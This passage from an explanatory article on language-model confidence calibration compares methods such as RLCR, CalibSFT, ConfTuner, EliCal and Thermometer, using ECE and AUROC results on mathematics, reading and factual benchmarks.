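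The proposition shows only that learning is slow, so a model could still move away from its initial behavior with enough training. Ordinary benchmark results are better than the training curves suggest. On eight mathematics benchmarks, RLCR raised AUROC from 0.72 to 0.82. Benchmark results may be better partly because benchmarks include questions the model always or never answers correctly, which are easier to tell apart, while RLCR trains only on questions the model gets right some of the time.

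Even so, the trained model's confidence fell much less than its accuracy on harder problems. Its accuracy was 39 percentage points lower on MinervaMath, a hard benchmark, than on the easier MATH-500, but its average confidence was only about 10 points lower.

### Spreading the confidences before training

Wang and colleagues' remedy, CalibSFT, is the fine-tuning stage that made routing and abstention work better in their experiments. It teaches the model to use the whole range of confidences before reinforcement learning starts:

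1. The model answers each training question 50 times, which gives a success rate $q$.
2. Each response gets a target confidence of $\frac{1}{2}q + \frac{1}{2}z$. If the success rate is 40%, correct answers get a target of 0.70 and wrong ones 0.20. The average target is still $0.4 \times 0.70 + 0.6 \times 0.20 = 0.40$.
3. The training set includes the same number of responses for each target value. Without this step, 61% of the targets would be exactly 0 or 1.
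4. The model learns the confidence from all the responses, but learns the reasoning and the answer only from the correct ones.

The table shows results on the mathematics benchmarks for five reinforcement learning methods, with and without CalibSFT. The last column is the effective number of confidence values, calculated from the entropy of their distribution. This number would be 10 for a model that used ten values equally often.

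| Method | ECE | AUROC | Effective number of values |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 0.145 → 0.086 | 0.824 → 0.863 | 6.9 → 49.4 |
| ReDoubt | 0.169 → 0.143 | 0.811 → 0.870 | 3.5 → 32.0 |
| CoCA | 0.200 → 0.185 | 0.807 → 0.856 | 4.9 → 26.2 |
| DCPO | 0.122 → 0.104 | 0.782 → 0.851 | 4.4 → 27.1 |
| C3RL | 0.281 → 0.144 | 0.684 → 0.797 | 2.0 → 5.7 |

C3RL allows only ten different values, and without CalibSFT, 83% of its responses had the same value. On eight benchmarks of other kinds, AUROC rose by 0.01 to 0.05. Average accuracy rose slightly on both sets.

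Results on the reading benchmark DROP show how a nearly constant confidence can look good. Without CalibSFT, DCPO had an ECE of only 0.02, but its AUROC was 0.59. Its accuracy was 83%, and its Brier score of 0.133 was hardly better than the 0.138 of a constant confidence equal to that accuracy. CalibSFT raised the AUROC to 0.76, but the ECE rose to 0.14 and the Brier score to 0.165, worse than a constant confidence would have achieved. A user who can recalibrate the confidences would still prefer the model with CalibSFT, because it more often gives correct answers higher confidence than incorrect ones.

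A wider spread doesn't guarantee better discrimination either. CalibSFT without reinforcement learning lowered AUROC on the non-mathematical benchmarks from 0.66 to 0.61. When Wang and colleagues left out step 3, the effective number of values after fine-tuning fell from 29.9 to 3.3, but AUROC rose slightly, from 0.80 to 0.82. Spreading the confidences is meant to give reinforcement learning more values to compare, so any benefit has to appear after that training.

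Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, avoid sampling confidences during training. Their loss uses the probability $q_i$ that the model assigns to each confidence from 0% to 100%:

$$\ell = \sum_{i=0}^{100} q_i\left(z - \frac{i}{100}\right)^2$$

So every value contributes to every update, whether or not the model would have stated it. But the gradient of this loss has the same factor $q_i$ as the one in Wang and colleagues' proposition, so updates to rare values are still small. ConfTuner removes the element of chance but not this obstacle, which may be one reason its results varied. Average ECE over five datasets fell from 0.28 to 0.11 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but only from 0.38 to 0.29 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

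### Too few labels

A model's estimates may also settle near its average accuracy because it has seen too few examples of right and wrong answers. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, trained a small add-on to a language model to predict, before the model answers, how likely its answer is to be correct. The training minimised squared error, so a model that can't distinguish the questions does best by predicting the average accuracy for all of them.

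Labelling answers as correct or wrong takes much more work than checking whether a model's answers agree with each other. EliCal therefore trains an add-on to the model in two stages. The add-on first learns from about 560,000 questions to predict how often 20 sampled answers agree with the model's main answer. It then learns to predict the actual success rate from only 1,000 labelled questions. The comparison method, Cal-Only, skips the first stage. The table shows averages over five sets of factual questions for Qwen2.5-7B, a model from 2024.

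| Method | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among 20 samples | 0.16 | 0.74 |
| Thermometer | 0.06 | 0.59 |
| Cal-Only, 1,000 labels | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| EliCal, 1,000 labels | 0.05 | 0.84 |

With all 560,000 labels, both EliCal and Cal-Only reached an AUROC of about 0.86. The first stage therefore makes most of the labels unnecessary, but it gives no advantage on these questions when labels are plentiful.

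Ni and colleagues write that Cal-Only and EliCal had similarly low ECEs in most cases, and that Cal-Only with few labels learned only global trends, such as a confidence close to the average accuracy. But with 1,000 labels, Cal-Only's ECE was three times EliCal's, so ECE alone would have been enough to identify the better method.

Thermometer, a form of temperature scaling, is a clearer example of low calibration error with weak discrimination. Its ECE was almost as good as EliCal's, but its AUROC was not far above chance. Ni and colleagues found that Thermometer and a similar method mostly set temperatures between 5 and 10. Temperatures that high lower confidence on all questions, which brings average confidence closer to accuracy but does little to separate right answers from wrong ones.
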